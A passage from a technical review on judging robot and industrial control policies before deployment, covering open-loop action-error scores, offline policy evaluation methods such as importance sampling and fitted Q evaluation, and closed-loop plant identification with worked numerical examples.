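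Raw error did much better in other groups. Both raw error and CI-MSE ranked five checkpoints of one model perfectly. This doesn't contradict the robomimic result, because these checkpoints were 20,000 training steps apart, their success rate rose steadily from 7.5% to 27.5%, and the score was the error of the finished actions instead of the training loss.

Most of the improvement came from the critical intervals. Adding only them to raw error strengthened the correlation from −0.61 to −0.78, while adding only temporal ensembling gave −0.67 and adding only time warping gave −0.68. The agent's boundaries do not have to be exact, since the correlation persisted when the researchers shifted the intervals by up to 40% of their length.

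The reported 95% interval for the correlation of −0.87 is −0.90 to −0.80, but it accounts only for chance variation in the attempts. A different set of policies might give a different result, and 25 of these 27 were versions of a single model, X-VLA.

The researchers also tested the policies in conditions absent from training, using validation demonstrations from those conditions. With objects in new positions, the correlation was −0.88 for CI-MSE and −0.77 for raw error. With new backgrounds and table textures, the correlations were about equal (−0.66 and −0.68). On five new tasks, CI-MSE had the stronger correlation (−0.69 against −0.36), but choosing by either score gave a policy 12 points worse than the best. Many policies almost never succeeded on the new tasks or backgrounds, which made them hard to rank.

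The real-arm tests covered pouring water, placing a computer mouse on its pad, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. For each task, Huang and colleagues compared four policies trained on different amounts of data, once in new environments and once with new objects. They judged how far each attempt got, compared attempts in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. CI-MSE ranked the policies better than raw error in five of the eight comparisons, equally well in two and worse in one. The best policy had the lowest CI-MSE in four comparisons and the lowest raw error in two.

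The worst result was for unplugging a charger in new environments, where the policy that came out best on both scores was actually the worst of the four, 358 Elo points below the best. With that gap, the better policy should win about 89% of head-to-head comparisons, counting ties as half. For the charger and towel tasks, different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations, so a policy could get a high error just for moving in a different style.

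Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that CI-MSE can penalize a valid method that no demonstrator used, and that it is less suitable for long tasks that depend on planning or memory. It would not detect a failure like Cowling's motionless robot arms either, because it still relies only on demonstrations.

### Resistance to sensor error that disappears in closed loop

Some open-loop tests measure robustness instead of accuracy. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, studied how much an error in an object's measured position changes a policy's actions. The policies learned Square and another robomimic task, Can, in which the arm moves a drink can to a bin. Malili added random noise to the object's position in the training data, a common way to make a policy less sensitive to imperfect measurements.

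The policies learned to rely partly on readings of the arm's own position. Human demonstrators steer toward the object, so the position of the arm is a clue to where the object is. A policy can combine this clue with the noisy reading:

estimate = clue + α × (reading − clue), where α = V / (V + s²)

Here s² is the variance of the noise, and V is the variance of the clue's error. On Square, diffusion policies behaved as if the clue were accurate to about 6.5 mm, which makes V about 42 mm². With 12 mm of noise, α is 42/(42 + 144), or 0.23, so a 10 mm error in a reading should shift the estimate by 2.3 mm.

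Malili moved the object reading by 5 mm in each direction at recorded states and measured α as the resulting change in the action, relative to the change for a policy trained without noise. Malili then calculated V from policies trained with 12 mm of noise and used it to predict α at other noise levels, with an average error of 0.025. The policies did resist sensor error in open loop, and the amount of resistance was predictable.

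Malili ran the policies in closed loop with a constant 10 mm error in the object reading and recorded where the gripper first closed. The error shifted the gripper by more than α predicted in all 15 policies that allowed a fair test, though for one the difference was within the margin of error. In 8 of the 15, the shift was at least 80% as large as for a policy trained without noise.

The clue fails because the human is no longer steering. The policy moves the arm toward the object's position in the faulty reading, so the arm's position begins to match the reading. Until the gripper touches the object, the policy's inputs are the same as if the object really were 10 mm away.

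### Calibrating a score against rollouts

Among 16 diffusion policies, those with lower α succeeded less often even when the sensor readings were perfect, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between α and success. A team that took a low α as a sign of robustness would therefore choose the wrong policy. On the Can task, policies trained without noise always succeeded, while those trained with 6, 12 and 24 mm of noise succeeded 88%, 65% and 22% of the time.

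So α is misleading as a measure of closed-loop robustness, but it might still predict success. Malili tested this on Can in four steps:

1. run diffusion policies trained at the four existing noise levels, including zero;
2. plot their success against the logarithm of α and join the points with straight lines;
3. train new policies with 9 and 18 mm of noise and measure their α on recorded states;
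4. read their expected success off the curve, record the prediction, and only then run them.

With 18 mm of noise, α was 0.137. The neighboring points on the curve were α = 0.087, with 22% success, and α = 0.25, with 65%. On a logarithmic scale, 0.137 is about 43% of the way between them, which gives a predicted success rate of about 40%. The policies succeeded in 45 of 120 attempts, or 37.5%. With 9 mm of noise, the predicted rate was 76%, and the policies succeeded in 91 of 120 attempts, also 76%.

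The calibration applies only to similar policies on the same task. For 16 simpler networks, the rank correlation between α and success was only 0.34. Diffusion policies with an α of 0.093 on Square succeeded 43% of the time, about twice as often as those with an α of 0.087 on Can.

The amount of training noise predicted success on the Can task just as well as α did, so the experiment does not show that a low α causes failure. If a team changed α in some other way, such as by adding demonstrations, the curve might not hold. All of these tests took place in simulation with artificial noise.

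### When an open-loop score ranks policies usefully

Policies for the same task are easiest to rank when they differ widely in quality. *WorldToken* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.98 between action error and success for 50 policies on RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark. According to the paper, this figure describes the overall trend and does not apply to neighboring checkpoints.

Using similar architectures also helps, but even then a strong correlation may add little information. Cowling trained 20 ACT policies on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Their action error correlated at −0.88 with real success, but the number of demonstrations alone would have produced about −0.89. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, those with lower error did not succeed more often. The error mostly reflected how much data each policy had seen, which the team already knew. Before relying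 on a score, engineers should check that it predicts success better than simple facts such as the amount of data or training noise.

The score should mainly measure the decisive moments of a task. Failures that the demonstrations cannot contain need separate tests. The same people should record the training and validation demonstrations, or different people should at least follow the same procedure.

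A calibration curve is reliable only within the range of policies used to build it, and each policy needs enough real trials. With ten attempts per policy, the usual number in Cowling's experiment, each success rate has an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points. Ten attempts are therefore enough to tell a good policy from a bad one, but not to choose between two good ones. With 60 attempts, the uncertainty falls to about 6 points.

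## Estimating a policy's performance from logged data

Action error measures how closely a policy's actions match the logged ones. Offline policy evaluation (OPE) uses the same log to estimate the return the policy would collect if it ran the system. The logged rewards resulted from the old controller's actions, so every method has to correct for the difference between that controller and the new policy. Methods that do this without simulating the plant either reweight the logged episodes or learn the long-run value of individual actions.

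### Estimating, ranking and choosing

Engineers may want to estimate a policy's return, rank several policies, or pick one to try. A method can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) measures them separately. Its DOPE benchmark reports the absolute error of the estimated return, the rank correlation with true returns, and regret@1.

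Suppose three policies would succeed in 80%, 70% and 20% of attempts. One method estimates 50%, 40% and 10%. It ranks the policies correctly, so its regret@1 is zero. But its errors average 23 percentage points, and a gate that requires an estimated success rate of 60% would block both good policies. Another method estimates 78%, 79% and 21%. Its errors average only 4 points, but it ranks the second-best policy first, so its regret@1 is 10 points.

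Some methods try only to rank policies. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) trains a model to rank policies for simulated robots, using 30 other policies whose performance is already known. To do this on a real machine, a team would first need closed-loop results for that many earlier policies.

### Reweighting logged episodes

If the logging controller varies its actions at random, some logged episodes will resemble what the candidate would have done. *Importance sampling* gives those episodes more weight.

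Let b(a|s) be the probability that the logging controller takes action a in state s, and π(a|s) the same probability for the candidate. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a whole episode as a product:

P(episode under π) = P(s_0) × product over t of [ π(a_t|s_t) × P(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t) ]

For the logging controller, b replaces π. The starting state and the plant's responses have the same probabilities in both cases, so they cancel in the ratio:

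W = P(episode under π) / P(episode under b) = product over t of [ π(a_t|s_t) / b(a_t|s_t) ]

An engineer can therefore compute W without knowing how the plant works. The estimate is the average of W × return over the logged episodes. Its expected value is a sum over all possible episodes:

sum of [ P(episode under b) × W × return ] = sum of [ P(episode under π) × return ]

The right-hand side is the candidate's expected return, so the estimate is unbiased. This requires the logging controller to have some chance of taking every action the candidate might take.

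In an example with a single decision, the old controller randomly runs one chiller 80% of the time and two chillers 20% of the time, and the candidate would choose each option half the time. Running one chiller uses 100 kWh and running two uses 90 kWh, so the candidate's true average is 95 kWh. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for one chiller and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for two. Over many logged decisions, the estimate approaches 0.8 × 0.625 × 100 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 90 = 95 kWh, which matches the true average.

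A short log can give a poor estimate. Suppose that in ten decisions the old controller happens to run two chillers only once. The estimate is then (9 × 0.625 × 100 + 2.5 × 90)/10 = 78.75 kWh, which is less than either option uses. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights, 8.125, instead of the number of decisions, and gives 96.9 kWh. Its estimate of the return always lies within the range of the logged returns. It is biased, but the bias disappears as the log grows.

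The *per-step* version uses the fact that an action cannot affect earlier rewards. It multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

estimate = average over episodes of [ sum over t of W_t × r_t ]

Here W_t is the product of the ratios from step 0 to step t. The later ratios average 1, so leaving them out removes noise without changing the expected value. In a 50-step episode, the weight on the first reward contains one ratio instead of 50, but the weight on the last reward still contains all 50.

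### How variance grows with the horizon

Multiplying many ratios makes the weights extremely uneven. Suppose the logging controller adds normally distributed exploration noise to its actions. The candidate adds the same noise, but its mean action differs by δ standard deviations of that noise. If z is the noise in a logged action, measured in standard deviations and in the direction of the candidate's shift, the ratio for that step is

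w = exp(δz − δ²/2)

The average of w is 1, but the average of w² is exp(δ²). If the two controllers differ by half a standard deviation at every step (δ = 0.5), the average of w² is e^0.25, or about 1.28, for one step and e^(0.25H) for H steps. Dividing the number of logged episodes by e^(0.25H) gives the effective sample size, which is roughly how many runs of the candidate would be equally informative.

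| Steps per episode | Expected squared weight | Effective sample from 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 820 |
| 20 | 148 | 67 |
| 50 | 268,000 | 0.04 |

At 50 steps, matching one run of the candidate takes about 268,000 logged episodes. The median weight is 0.002, so most episodes contribute almost nothing to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased only because a few very rare episodes have enormous weights, and a log of ordinary size probably contains none of them.

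Real plants have longer episodes and fewer of them. *NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a power network that responds every five minutes. A year of its data, divided into weeks, makes about 52 episodes of 2,016 steps each. Even if the candidate differed from the old controller by a tenth of a standard deviation at each step, the expected squared weight would be about 570 million.

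More exploration noise would make the difference between the two controllers' actions smaller relative to the noise, but it would also disturb the plant more. On the one-line plant, candidate A's action differs from the old controller's by 0.2 x. For that difference to be typically half the noise's standard deviation, the old controller would need noise with a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is larger than that of the plant's own disturbances. The standard deviation of x would then rise from 1.9 to 2.9.

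The weighted and per-step versions reduce the variance but still multiply ratios over many steps. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares many OPE methods and finds that horizon length is the main cause of poor estimates.

### Deterministic controllers

Importance sampling fails if the logging controller is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, as many industrial controllers do. If the candidate is also deterministic and would choose a different action at least once in every logged episode, it could not have produced any of those episodes, so every weight is zero. The ordinary estimate is then a return of 0, however good the candidate is, and the weighted estimate is undefined because it divides zero by zero. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*,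 rule out importance sampling for many robot policies because those policies are deterministic and the logging probabilities are often unknown.

To include importance sampling in their tests, Fu and colleagues estimated the logging probabilities by fitting a stochastic policy to the logged actions, and they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the deterministic candidates. These approximations make the formula computable but add no information about untried actions. If the logging and candidate controllers both have noise of that size and their actions differ by 0.1, the typical ratio for one step is around e^−50.

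*Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) reports more accurate estimates with the true logging probabilities than DOPE obtained with estimated ones. Online shops and music services can easily record these probabilities. A plant operator could record them too if the old controller made small random changes within safe limits, but this would only help with future logs.

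### Fitted Q evaluation

*Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) needs no action probabilities from the logging controller. It learns a function Q(s, a), the expected return if the plant is in state s, takes action a and follows the candidate from then on. Each logged step provides a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s'. The algorithm is:

1. start with Q = 0 everywhere;
2. for every logged step, calculate the target y = r + γ Q(s', π(s')), or y = r if the episode ends there;
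3. fit a new Q by regression, so that it predicts y from s and a;
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 until Q settles;
5. average Q(s_0, π(s_0)) over the starting states in the log.

Here π(s) is the candidate's action in state s. If the candidate acts at random, the algorithm averages Q over its possible actions. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count less. The target uses the immediate reward from the logged action, but the candidate chooses the next action.

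As an example, take three logged two-hour episodes from a building:

| Episode | First hour | Building afterwards | Second hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one chiller, cost 4 | warm | two chillers, cost 7 |
| 2 | two chillers, cost 5 | cool | two chillers, cost 5 |
| 3 | one chiller, cost 4 | cool | one chiller, cost 3 |

The candidate policy runs two chillers in the first hour. In the second hour, it runs one if the building is cool and two if it is warm. None of the three logged episodes follows this policy throughout, so importance sampling would give each a weight of zero.

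With γ = 1, the first round of FQE learns the second-hour rewards: −7 for two chillers in a warm building, −5 for two in a cool one and −3 for one in a cool one. In the second round, the targets for the first hour are:

- episode 1: −4 + Q(warm, two chillers) = −11
- episode 2: −5 + Q(cool, one chiller) = −8
- episode 3: −4 + Q(cool, one chiller) = −7

The regression averages the two targets for starting with one chiller, which gives −9. Starting with two gives −8. The candidate policy starts with two, so FQE estimates a total cost of 8, although the logged episodes cost 11, 10 and 7. The estimate in effect combines the first hour of episode 2 with the second hour of episode 3.

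This is valid only if the state includes everything that affects later costs. Episode 3 may have been on a mild day, which would explain why one chiller was enough. If the state leaves out the weather, FQE applies the cost of a mild day to a hot one. FQE also needs data that includes the candidate's actions. If the candidate ran one chiller in a warm building, the log would contain no example, and a neural network would extrapolate.

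Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids the product of ratios, but errors in the estimated Q-function enter the next round's training targets and can build up. The estimate also depends on the network and the training settings. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that calibrating an OPE method's settings typically requires information beyond the logged data.

### Doubly robust estimators and visit ratios

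A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a learned Q and uses importance weights to correct its errors. For a single decision,

estimate = average of [ V(s) + w × (r − Q(s, a)) ]

where V(s) is the average of Q over the candidate's actions in state s. If Q is correct, the correction averages zero even if the weights are wrong. If the weights are correct, the errors in Q cancel out on average. The estimator therefore needs only one of the two to be correct.

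If Q wrongly predicts 100 kWh for both options in the earlier example of ten chiller decisions, the prediction is still right for nine of them, and their correction is zero. For the other decision, the correction is 2.5 × (90 − 100) = −25. The estimate is 100 − 25/10 = 97.5 kWh, much closer to the true 95 than the 78.75 from ordinary importance sampling.

For longer episodes, the estimator applies the same correction backward from the last step:

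D_t = V(s_t) + w_t × (r_t + γ D_(t+1) − Q(s_t, a_t))

An accurate Q keeps the corrections small, which reduces the variance. The weights still multiply over time, so errors in Q late in a long episode can make the corrections very noisy. If the logs come from a deterministic policy, the correction does not work, and the estimate is only as accurate as Q.

The DICE family of methods replaces the product of ratios with a single ratio for each combination of state and action:

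ratio(s, a) = how often the candidate would reach (s, a) / how often the log contains it

The estimated performance is then a weighted average of the logged rewards. Suppose a building is warm in 30% of the logged hours but would be warm in only 10% under the candidate policy. If a warm hour carries a penalty of 9 and a cool hour a penalty of 5, whatever the action, the logged average penalty is 6.2 and the estimate for the candidate is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4.

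The log does not contain the figure of 10%, so DICE methods infer it from a balance condition. In the long run, the candidate must enter each state as often as it leaves it, and the log shows which states follow each action. With discounting, the condition also includes the starting states. One network represents the ratios, and training adjusts a second network to find where they violate the balance most. This approach does not need logging probabilities or a product over the horizon, but it still requires a complete state and a log that covers the candidate's actions. Training the two networks together can also be difficult.

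### Tests on simulated control tasks

Fu and colleagues tested these methods on two groups of simulated tasks. In the first group, the logs came from agents that were still learning and so tried many actions, and the candidates came from offline training on the same logs. In the harder second group, the logs include narrow expert data and purely random behavior, and the candidates mostly came from separate training runs. They ran every candidate for at least 1,000 episodes to find its true return. The table gives the median rank correlation over the tasks in each group.

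| Method | Broad logs, similar candidates | Varied logs, separate candidates |
|---|---|---|
| FQE (squared-error loss) | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Doubly robust | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Importance sampling (weighted, per-step) | −0.17 | 0.23 |
| DICE | −0.11 | −0.19 |

FQE ranked policies usefully in the first group. A method that simulates the candidate inside a learned model did better, with a median correlation of 0.90. No method ranked policies well in the second group. The differences among the best three methods in that group are too small to matter, since the correlation for a single task typically has a standard error of about 0.3.

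Results varied widely between tasks, which the medians don't show. Importance sampling was among the best methods for evaluating policies that make a simulated humanoid run, with a correlation of 0.91. On that task, two implementations of FQE had correlations of 0.74 and −0.02, although their medians over all tasks were almost equal. When the better of the two was wrong, it typically overestimated poor policies severely, which is dangerous if the estimate is used as a gate.

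Fu and colleagues rescaled returns so that the best policy in each set scores 1 and the worst scores 0, then measured regret@1, the gap between the best policy's score and the chosen policy's. In the harder group, FQE had the lowest average regret@1, but importance sampling had the lowest median, at 0.18 against 0.24. If the policies' scores were evenly spaced, a random pick would have an average regret of 0.5, so both methods usually helped. Both could also fail completely. On a task where a simulated hand moves a ball to a target, FQE's regret was 0.17 with logs of human demonstrations but 1.00 with logs of an expert policy, where it picked the worst candidate.

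The hardest tasks had a four-legged robot walk through a maze, with a reward only at the goal. None of the methods estimated the returns accurately, and only importance sampling had correlations consistently above zero.

Poor coverage of the candidate's behavior probably explains much of the gap between the two groups. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) tested this by mixing data from the candidate with data from a very different policy. Most methods became less accurate as the candidate's share of the data fell.

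### Logs that resemble industrial data

Qin and colleagues built NeoRL because earlier benchmarks used logs with far more exploration than a working plant would allow. Its 52 tasks include an industrial control problem modeled on turbines and chemical reactors, energy storage in buildings, stock trading and simulated robots. The logging controllers deliberately perform at only about 25, 50 or 75% of an expert's level. They add random variation to their standard action in at most a fifth of cases.

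The researchers trained policies with seven learning methods and many settings. For each method, they chose one policy, either by running all the candidates or by using FQE or weighted importance sampling on separate test logs. They ranked the seven chosen policies together with the old controller and two other baselines. The table shows average ranks out of ten, where 1 is best. CQL is an offline reinforcement learning method that gives low values to actions outside the data.

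| Policy | Chosen by running the candidates | Chosen by FQE | Chosen by weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 2.19 | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| Imitation of the log | 5.04 | 3.33 | 3.77 |
| Old controller, without random variation | 4.88 | 3.33 | 3.69 |

Training produced CQL policies that were clearly better than the old controller, but offline selection often failed to pick them. The old controller's rank improves in the last two columns only because the policies chosen to compete with it are worse. Under FQE, its lead over CQL could be due to chance, but a team that followed this fully offline process would still, on average, have done no better than by keeping its old controller. Both OPE methods sometimes gave high scores to very poor policies, or similar scores to policies with very different returns.

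In *Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2020) reviewed the available methods and their assumptions for use in buildings. Because building logs come from deterministic controllers and cover few combinations of state and action, the researchers chose to run the candidate policies in a model learned from the logs. They repeatedly resampled the data to correct for bias and measure uncertainty. In a simulation study of ten policies, their energy estimates were off by 1.84% on average and their comfort estimates by 14.1%. The ten policies came from imitation learning, which may have kept them close to the logged behavior and made them easier to evaluate. A 14% error in the comfort estimate could also determine whether a policy passes a gate, even when the energy estimate is accurate.

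### Off-policy classification for grasping

Irpan and colleagues developed a method for evaluating policies that choose the action with the highest value under a learned Q-function. It is for tasks that end in success or failure, such as grasping an object. Irpan and colleagues call an action "feasible" if the best possible policy could still succeed after it, and "catastrophic" if no policy could. A good Q-function should give feasible actions higher values than catastrophic ones.

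The log provides only some of the labels. If an episode succeeded, every action in it was feasible. If it failed, one action may have ruined it, but the log does not show which. The researchers therefore compare successful episodes with the whole log instead of with known mistakes. The version that worked best on the robot is

SoftOPC = average Q over steps in successful episodes − average Q over all steps

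A Q-function that averages 0.8 on successful episodes and 0.5 across all episodes scores 0.3. Another that averages 0.95 and 0.90 scores only 0.05, because it hardly separates successful episodes from the rest. The score can only rank policies, because it does not estimate their success rates.

The researchers tested 15 grasping models, whose success rates ranged from 17% to 91%, on a real robot arm. They calculated the scores from 4,000 recorded real-robot episodes that used other objects. SoftOPC had a rank correlation of 0.94 with real success. Q's usual training error had a correlation of −0.51 in simulation with new objects and +0.48 on the real robot, so a team could not rely on its sign. Another baseline reached 0.78 in that simulation but 0.50 on the robot.

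This is strong evidence from real hardware, although the wide range of success rates made the models easier to rank. In *Off-Policy Classification* (2019), a shorter account for general readers, Irpan explains that the method assumes a task without randomness. In the video game Pong, SoftOPC's correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.67 when the game repeated the previous action at random in 10% of steps, and to 0.58 when it did so in 25%. SoftOPC also depends on the scale of Q, since doubling every value doubles the score without changing the policy's actions.

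### RoboFQE

*RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applies FQE to robot policies that work from camera images and written instructions. Such data are difficult for FQE because images contain far more numbers than a list of sensor readings, and robot logs often don't record whether the task succeeded. RoboFQE processes the images with DINOv3, a network pretrained on a large image collection, and uses a separate vision-language model to judge success from the final image. The FQE target is that judgment (0 or 1) at the last step and γ Q(s', π(s')) at every earlier step. The candidate policy only proposes actions for recorded images and never controls the robot.

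The main test used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The data for each of four task groups included 500 human demonstrations and 250 attempts by partly trained policies. The researchers compared RoboFQE with three video world models, which generate the images that would follow the candidate's actions. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true return.

| Task group (maximum steps) | RoboFQE | Cosmos 2.5-AC | Ctrl-World | WorldGym |
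|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (220) | 3.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% | 24.2% |
| Object (280) | 4.6% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal (300) | 2.3% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 50.0% |
| Long (520) | 5.6% | 54.4% | 58.8% | 69.2% |

RoboFQE was the most accurate in every group, and its advantage was largest on the longest tasks. Its accuracy depended heavily on the pretrained image network. When the researchers trained one from scratch instead, the error on the Long group rose to 32%.

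The return in this test depends on how quickly a policy succeeds as well as how often. With γ = 0.99, a success after n steps counts as 0.99^n, so a policy that succeeds 80% of the time after 400 steps has a return of 0.014, lower than the 0.032 of a policy that succeeds 40% of the time after 250 steps. RoboFQE was best at ranking policies by discounted return in all four groups, but the better world models made slightly less serious errors than RoboFQE when ranking the three shorter groups by success rate. Each ranking covered only four checkpoints from one training run, so neither result shows how well RoboFQE would compare policies of different designs.

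On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with chains of five tasks, the researchers used γ = 1. The candidate policy completed 4.32 tasks in a row on average, while RoboFQE estimated 3.61 and the best world model estimated 1.59. RoboFQE's error grew along the chain. Its estimated success rate for all five tasks was 54%, compared with a true rate of 76%, so a gate requiring an estimate of at least 70% would have blocked this policy.

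The researchers also evaluated three policies that stacked blocks with a real arm, with success rates of 33%, 58.5% and 81%. RoboFQE's average error was 7.5%, compared with 10.3% for the best world model, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The correlation with true success was 0.90 for RoboFQE and at most 0.68 for the world models, though this is weak evidence with only three policies. RoboFQE achieved these results even though the automatic judge had labeled only 83% of the recorded outcomes correctly.

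Deng and colleagues describe two ways RoboFQE fails. It fails when the data contain only human demonstrations, which nearly always succeed. Without failed attempts, Q becomes too optimistic, and the error rose to between 19 and 31% on the four LIBERO groups. It also fails when the candidate's actions are unlike any in the data. When Deng and colleagues added a policy that acted at random and never succeeded, RoboFQE gave it a return of about 0.18 to 0.25 on the Spatial tasks, similar to that of a trained policy, and the correlation between estimated and true returns fell from 0.93 to 0.54. The researchers recommend the method for policies that stay close to the recorded behavior, such as checkpoints from the same training process.

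### Attempts that run out of time

Robot trials usually have a time limit, and a log may not show whether a robot had failed or just needed another minute. If an evaluation method counts every timeout as a failure, it underestimates policies that drop an object and try again. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. In control theory, "liveness" refers to whether a system eventually reaches a goal.

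Their value function is −1 at the goal and approaches 1 as success becomes more distant:

V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ × min( l(s), V(s') )

At first, l(s) is −1 for goal states and 1 for all others. A state k steps before success then has V = 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.99, V is −0.21 at 50 steps and 0.73 at 200. An engineer can invert the formula to estimate the number of steps from a value.

The method first learns these values from the successful episodes, then uses them as l(s) in a second round over all episodes. Suppose a robot is holding a bowl when time runs out, and in successful episodes a similar scene came 60 steps before the end. In the second round, that state gets a value of about −0.1 instead of 1, and the values of earlier states in the same episode also improve.

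Wang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks and on a real robot arm that a person controlled remotely to fold a towel. It was better than standard methods at detecting when success was achievable, more than doubling the next-best score on the towel task. It was somewhat worse at detecting when success was not achievable, because some failed attempts look much like successful ones. If the method is used to decide which policies may run, overestimating success in this way could let a bad policy through.

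The method also requires episodes from the policy under evaluation, and the main tests used 150 to 200 of them. It therefore cannot help engineers decide whether to allow a first closed-loop trial, though it could help them learn more from later trials.

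## Actions the logs do not cover

Every offline estimate of a candidate controller's performance relies on logged examples of what the plant did after similar actions in similar states. The state-action pairs that the log covers are its *support*. For a pair outside the support, the estimate depends on the model's assumptions, not data. If the log comes from one controller that always takes the same action in a given state, nearly everything a different controller would do is outside the support.

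### Why one log fits many plants

Suppose an engineer knows the form of the one-line plant but not its two constants:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

The logging controller always applies u = −0.35 x, so the log follows

x(t+1) = (a − 0.35 b) x(t) + w(t)

Regression on the log gives a − 0.35 b = 0.85, and every pair (a, b) that satisfies this equation fits the log equally well. These pairs include the true values (1.2, 1), but also (0.85, 0), where the action has no effect, and (0.5, −1), where the action has the opposite of its true effect.

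The models' predictions differ as soon as the gain changes. The table shows the factor by which each model multiplies x per step under the old controller and under the two candidates from the earlier examples.

| Model (a, b) | Old controller, u = −0.35 x | A, u = −0.55 x | B, u = −0.15 x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1), the true plant | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| (0.85, 0) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| (0.5, −1) | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.65 |

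The second model predicts a safe decay for B, and the third predicts that B is the better candidate and A the unstable one.

A longer log of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the three models. After 10,000 steps, the standard error of the combined factor is only about 0.005, but all three still fit.

Control engineers have long faced this problem because they often have to identify a plant while its controller is running. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, work through the same example and point out that knowing the controller's gain does not help, but knowing a from physics would, because the equation then gives b. They also show that an engineer generally cannot use the same data to check whether they were sufficient. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) likewise warns that constants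 identifiable in an open-loop experiment may not be identifiable from data recorded under feedback.

### Test signals on a running plant

To separate a from b, the action has to vary for reasons unrelated to the state. Suppose the old controller adds a small random number d to each action. The log then follows

x(t+1) = 0.85 x(t) + b d(t) + w(t)

and regression can estimate b from the plant's response to d. If d has standard deviation σ, the standard error of b after n steps is about 1/(σ√n). With σ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, it is 0.1. The predicted factor for B is then 1.05 with a standard error of about 0.02, which is good evidence that B is unstable.

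This signal raises the variance of x by only 1%, but the experiment takes five weeks at one step every five minutes. A signal with σ = 1 would measure b equally well in 100 steps, or about eight hours, but it would double the variance of x.

Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues, in *Least costly identification experiment for control*, treat the extra variation caused by the test signal as a loss of product quality and look for the least disruptive experiment that gives an accurate enough model. If limiting the disturbance matters most, they run a weak signal for as long as the plant allows. If saving time matters most, they use the strongest signal the actuators can take. In a robot experiment reported in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), a stronger signal pushed the robot further off its intended path.

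Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*, limit how far the test signal may move the output. At every step, their method updates its estimate of the plant and picks an informative signal that is predicted to keep the output within the limit, or adds no signal if none qualifies. Early in the experiment, though, that prediction depends on a rough estimate of the plant.

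An engineer can also switch between two controllers that both work. Running a gain of 0.45 for part of the time gives a second equation, a − 0.45 b = 0.75. Subtracting it from the first gives b = 1, and then a = 1.2. Gustavsson and colleagues show that two suitable controllers are enough to identify any linear plant with one input and one output. Old logs may already contain such a switch if someone retuned the controller.

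Some controllers produce informative logs without any test signal. Suppose the old controller also used the previous reading:

u(t) = −0.35 x(t) − 0.1 x(t−1)

In the log, x(t+1) would then depend on x(t−1) with a coefficient of −0.1 b, from which b can be calculated. Hu and colleagues give a general condition for this, that the controller must be complex enough, or the delay long enough, compared with the plant. Bombois and colleagues call such an experiment "costless", although the wait for enough data may be too long. The method also requires knowing the plant's structure, because if the plant itself might respond to x(t−1), the log can't show how much of the coefficient comes from the controller.

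Feedback can even make an experiment more efficient. For a simple plant with a limit on output variance, Gustavsson and colleagues found that the most informative experiment uses feedback to reduce the variance, then adds a test signal that raises it to the limit. On the one-line plant, a gain of 1.2 would cancel each deviation in one step and leave x with a variance of 1. The engineer could then add a signal with a variance of 2.6 without making x vary more than in the old log, and could estimate b with a standard error of 0.1 in about 40 steps. But the engineer would already need to know a and b to choose that gain.

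### Missing actions and missing states

Random variation in the old controller's actions adds missing actions to the log but few of the missing states. With σ = 0.1, the standard deviation of x is still about 1.9, so the log contains almost no deviations beyond 8. Under candidate B, the standard deviation would reach 42 after 50 steps.

If the plant is exactly linear, the missing states are harmless, because a and b are the same everywhere. But real equipment has limits. If the actuator can deliver at most 3 units in either direction, the old controller exceeds that limit only when it responds to a deviation above 8.6. This almost never happens, so the log looks the same as it would without the limit. Once the deviation passes 15, however, the plant adds more than 3 units per step by itself, and no controller can bring it back. Candidate B would eventually push the plant into that region,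 and nothing in the log shows that the region exists.

Someone has to take the plant into such states to collect data on them. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir, 2026) proves guarantees for a learning method, assuming data that cover both states and actions, for example from a simulator that restarts in many different states. Operators can rarely restart a plant that way, and they would refuse to start it at a dangerous deviation.

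### Why trained policies find the overestimates

A learned value function Q(s, a) returns a number for every action, including actions that never appear in the log. Researchers call the error in its values for those unlogged actions *extrapolation error*. These errors can be positive or negative, so they may partly cancel for a policy chosen without reference to Q. A policy trained to maximize Q favors actions with large positive errors.

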